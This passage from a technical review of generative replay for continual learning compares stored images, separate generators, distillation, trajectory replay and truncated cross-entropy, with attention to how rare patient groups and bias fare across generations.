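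The ten real images have correct labels and never change, whereas the generator can produce unlimited images but its errors can grow. Suppose the solver needs to learn the group's average value of an image feature that has a standard deviation of 1 within the group. The average of ten real images has a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for a generator that learned the group from 200 real images. If each later generator learns the group from 200 samples of the previous one, its estimate is no more accurate than that of the ten real images by the twentieth generator. If every generator also shifts the average by 0.05 in the same direction, the ten real images give the more accurate estimate from the sixth generator on.

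For a short chain, the generator may well be the better choice, even for a rare group, but a long chain or a generator with a consistent bias favours the store. Choosing the stored images by group would strengthen the case for the store, because the same 500 places could hold 100 patients from the rare group instead of ten.

Shen and colleagues found that generated faces were more varied than stored ones on three scores, each for 500 images: 39.6 against 38.5 for variety across the whole set, 0.42 against 0.38 for differences in content, and 0.56 against 0.52 for visible differences. These scores measure how much the images differ, but not whether real faces differ in the same ways. A perfect generator would only match the variety of a random sample of real faces, so the higher scores could mean that the stored set was narrower than the original data, or that generation added variety that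 real faces don't have.

More variety also did not guarantee better detection of fakes. After six tasks, plain generative replay ranked a fake above a real image 91.6% of the time on average, compared with 94.8% for the best method using stored images and about 96% for Shen and colleagues' method, which limits the harm from synthetic faces labelled "real". They reported no results for groups of people.

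### Separate generators

A single generator that learns every task has to copy all its old data again each time a new task arrives. If each hospital has its own generator, frozen once it has learned that hospital's images, hospital A's data is copied no more than once.

*Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (Lan, Taghia and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in which each device type had its own generator. The solver predicts how long a data packet takes to travel from a mobile device into the network, and each task combined one of three device types with a position or a pattern of movement. For each new task, the learner retrained only the generator for that device type, using the new data and that generator's own old samples. In a sequence of twelve tasks that alternated between two device types, each generator therefore went through six rounds of training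 instead of twelve.

Separate generators gave lower prediction errors and less forgetting than a single one in all eight task sequences. In the one sequence where the researchers doubled the size of the single generator's hidden layers, it still did worse than the separate generators, so their advantage there did not come simply from having more parameters. Each generator took up 2.4 MB of storage, compared with 170 MB for the raw data of one sequence.

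Lan and colleagues also measured errors on the longest delays separately, which few replay studies do for rare cases. Separate generators made smaller errors on these delays in nearly all the sequences. This is evidence that fewer copies and more specialised generators can help with the tail of a distribution as well as the average, although long delays are rare events and not a group of people.

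Separate generators have a disadvantage for a group that many hospitals treat. If ten hospitals each have 200 such patients, each separate generator learns from only 200, while a shared generator could combine what it learns from all ten hospitals. Whether this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of separation probably depends on how similar the patients look from one hospital to the next.

### Copying the old generator's predictions

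Generative distillation shortens no chain, but it makes each copy more accurate. It applies to diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a noisy image. The developer freezes the old model, generates images with it, and adds fresh noise to them. The new model then learns to make the same noise predictions ε as the old one:

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\big\|\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(\tilde x)-\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(\tilde x)\big\|^2$$

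where *x̃* is a noisy replayed image. The old model's prediction averages over all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, so it contains more information than any single finished image. A solver gains in the same way when it learns from full probabilities instead of a single label.

Distillation improved the class proportions as well as the image quality described earlier. In the comparison by Palma and colleagues, it reduced the divergence between the generated and correct class shares from 3.68 to 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 0.59 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. All classes were equally common, so these figures don't show how a rare class would fare.

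Distillation still drifts over long sequences of tasks. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* tested it on a sequence of 20 tasks, each with 50 ImageNet classes. Image quality levelled off between about the sixth and eleventh tasks, then deteriorated. The final FID, averaged over the tasks, was 69.0, compared with 11.7 for joint training.

The paper combines distillation with a version of elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changing parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The usual version treats each parameter separately. At high noise levels, however, a diffusion model's gradients for different images point in almost the same direction, so one direction can summarise much of what a task depends on. For each old task *k*, the new penalty is proportional to

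$$\big(\mu_k\cdot(\theta-\theta_k)\big)^2$$

where μ*ₖ* is the average gradient on that task, θ*ₖ* the parameters at the end of it, and θ the current parameters. Adding this to distillation lowered the final FID to 48.5 and cut forgetting, measured as the average rise in FID after a task was learned, from 46.2 to 15.2. The usual version of the penalty did not improve the final FID.

*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) explains why the two methods complement each other. Small mismatches in the replayed data can gradually move a model to parameters that still fit those data but are far from the ones that fitted the real data. The penalty keeps the model near its earlier parameters, which it learned when the task's real data were available.

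This anchor is probably weaker for rare groups. The penalty uses a gradient averaged over all the images in a task, so a group that makes up 2% of the images supplies only 2% of the terms in that average. Parameters that matter only for this group could therefore change with little penalty. The FID results are averages over tasks, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

### Following the old model's path

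Palma and colleagues' trajectory replay, published in October 2026, is designed for flow models. A flow model turns noise into an image in steps from time 0 to time 1. At each step, the network gives the velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next step. Ordinary replay trains the next model on the finished image, so errors made during these steps end up in the training data.

Trajectory replay never finishes the image:

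1. Freeze the old model and pick a random time *t* between 0 and 1.
2. Start from noise and follow the old model's velocities only as far as *t*.
3. Train the new model to give the same velocity as the old one at that point.
4. Train it in the usual way on real images from the new task.

If *v* is the new model's velocity, *b* the old model's, and *w* the weight of the old tasks, the loss is

$$L=w\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t)-b(x_t)\|^2+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2$$

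In the first term, *xₜ* is the point the old model reached at time *t*. In the second, *x*₁ is a new real image, *x*₀ is noise, and *x* is a mixture of the two, with more of the image at later times.

An error in following the path now changes only where the new model learns the old velocity, because the target is still the old model's output at that point. Stopping at a random time also halves the average computation needed to follow the path.

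Palma and colleagues proved that the best possible solution produces old and new images in the proportions *w* and 1 − *w*. In a test with two clusters of points, the old cluster's share of the generated points matched *w* at every setting from 0.1 to 0.9. The test therefore included a cluster with a 10% share, but it used only two-dimensional data and a single update.

The table gives their results on images when all tasks had equal weight. For the two smaller datasets, the two diffusion rows come from an earlier study. Lower is better for both FID and the divergence of the class shares.

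| Method | Fashion-MNIST, FID | Fashion-MNIST, class shares | CIFAR-10, FID | CIFAR-10, class shares | ImageNet-100, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, ordinary replay | 184.9 | 3.68 | 84.3 | 0.59 | 106.3 |
| Diffusion, generative distillation | 25.5 | 0.29 | 38.5 | 0.23 | 85.5 |
| Flow, ordinary replay | 63.9 | 0.53 | 92.4 | 0.74 | 91.3 |
| Flow, trajectory replay | 22.1 | 0.07 | 38.6 | 0.24 | 70.4 |
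| Flow, joint training | 12.5 | 0.04 | 25.9 | 0.10 | 50.7 |

Trajectory replay was far better than ordinary replay with the same kind of model. Tuning the replay ratio improved ordinary replay to an FID of 35.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 43.3 on CIFAR-10, but it was still worse than trajectory replay. Trajectory replay was clearly better than distillation on ImageNet-100 but no better on CIFAR-10.

A test on microscope images is closer to the hospital example. The model learned images of one type of human cell from three experiments done weeks apart, with differences in staining and imaging. After the third, the FID over all the experiments was 17.2 for trajectory replay and 22.2 for ordinary replay. For the oldest experiment alone, it was about 40 and 71, respectively. Most of the damage to the oldest images therefore did not show in the overall figure. Generative distillation did worse here than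 training without replay, so its success on everyday images may not carry over to medical ones.

The longest sequence in these experiments had five tasks. Every new model also inherits the old one's mistakes, as Palma and colleagues acknowledge. If the old model has already lost a fifth of the 2% group, a perfect copy will have the same loss. They report class shares and results by experiment, which is more than most evaluations do, but they did not measure a rare group within a class.

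### Ignoring what the model already predicts well

A language model tends to give its own text high probabilities, and training on that text makes it more confident still. *ForTIFAI* tries to break this loop with truncated cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss is

$$L(p)=\begin{cases}-\ln p & \text{if } p\le\gamma\\ 0 & \text{if } p>\gamma\end{cases}$$

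With the threshold γ set to 0.9, as in the main experiments, a token that the model predicts with 95% probability has no effect on training. In a simulation with a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

The researchers trained small, openly available Llama and Gemma models through six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and the researchers added new human text, whose share fell to about a sixth by the end. They tested whether a model preferred true statements from its training text to false ones, and counted a score below 75% as failure. On the text that had been rewritten most, Llama failed between the first and second generations with the ordinary loss and after three generations with the truncated loss. The researchers report this improvement as a factor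 of 2.3 in the abstract and 1.7 in the conclusion.

Its broader results are less convincing. On Wikipedia text, Llama's average over three tests fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with the ordinary loss, and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the truncated one. The truncated loss gave a better model from the start, but the decline was about the same.

The method also works on tokens, and a token's probability is a poor indicator of whether a text concerns a rare group. Most words in a report about an unusual patient are predictable, and some words in a report about a typical patient are surprising. The experiments measured general knowledge, grammar and reasoning, but did not track any group. Applying the idea to diffusion models and GANs, the usual generators for image replay, remains future work.

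### Generators trained on outside data

A learner can take all its replay samples from a generator that someone else trained, such as Stable Diffusion, and never retrain that generator. The learner then never copies its own output, and the generator's errors stay the same from round to round. But if only 0.5% of the generator's X-rays show patients from the group, the group will make up 0.5% of every replay set, whatever its share was at hospital A. An outside generator may also generate X-rays poorly.

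Adapting the generator to hospital A's real images can reduce both problems, but the result then depends on whether the generator also trains on its own samples. Shen and colleagues keep a large diffusion model fixed and train only small add-on modules for each task, but those modules learn partly from earlier synthetic faces, so the chain of copies continues. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with Stable Diffusion showed that restarting from the same outside model in every round doesn't break the chain either.

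Outside data also bring stereotyped associations between groups and labels. If an outside generator shows nearly all patients with a certain disease as men, the solver may learn to treat being male as a sign of that disease. Conditioning replay on the diagnosis would not correct this.

It is hard to say how much of a model's bias comes from outside data. The language model that Proskurina and colleagues studied already favoured male attorneys before it was trained on its own output, but that bias could have come from its general pretraining text or from the real biographies it was trained on next. Chen and colleagues' mixed results with Stable Diffusion don't settle the question either, because captions of real photographs guided the generated images.

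A developer can at least measure this bias before replay begins. While hospital A's images are still available, the developer can generate a set of images for each diagnosis and compare it with the real patients, checking both the mix of groups and how the disease looks in each group. If the generator then stays frozen and its prompts and settings don't change, the result still holds in every later round.
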